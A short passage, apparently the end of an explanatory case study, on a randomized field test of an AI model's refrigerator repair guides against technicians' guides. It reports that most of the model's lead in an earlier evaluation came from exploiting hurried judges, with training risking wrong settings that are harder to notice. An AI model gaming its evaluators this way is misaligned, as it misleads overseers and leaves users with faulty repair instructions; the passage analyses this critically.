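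The company assigned the guides to repairs at random, so differences between the refrigerators are unlikely to explain the results. The model's guides led to four more successful repairs per hundred, with a margin of error of just under four points. These guides had their original layout, so the result already includes any help the layout gave.

The model's guides are therefore probably slightly better than the technicians', but most of its lead in the original evaluation came from exploiting hurried judges. The company can reasonably use the guides, but it should stop training the model on verdicts reached in ten minutes, because more training on them could raise the win rate by making wrong settings even harder to notice.
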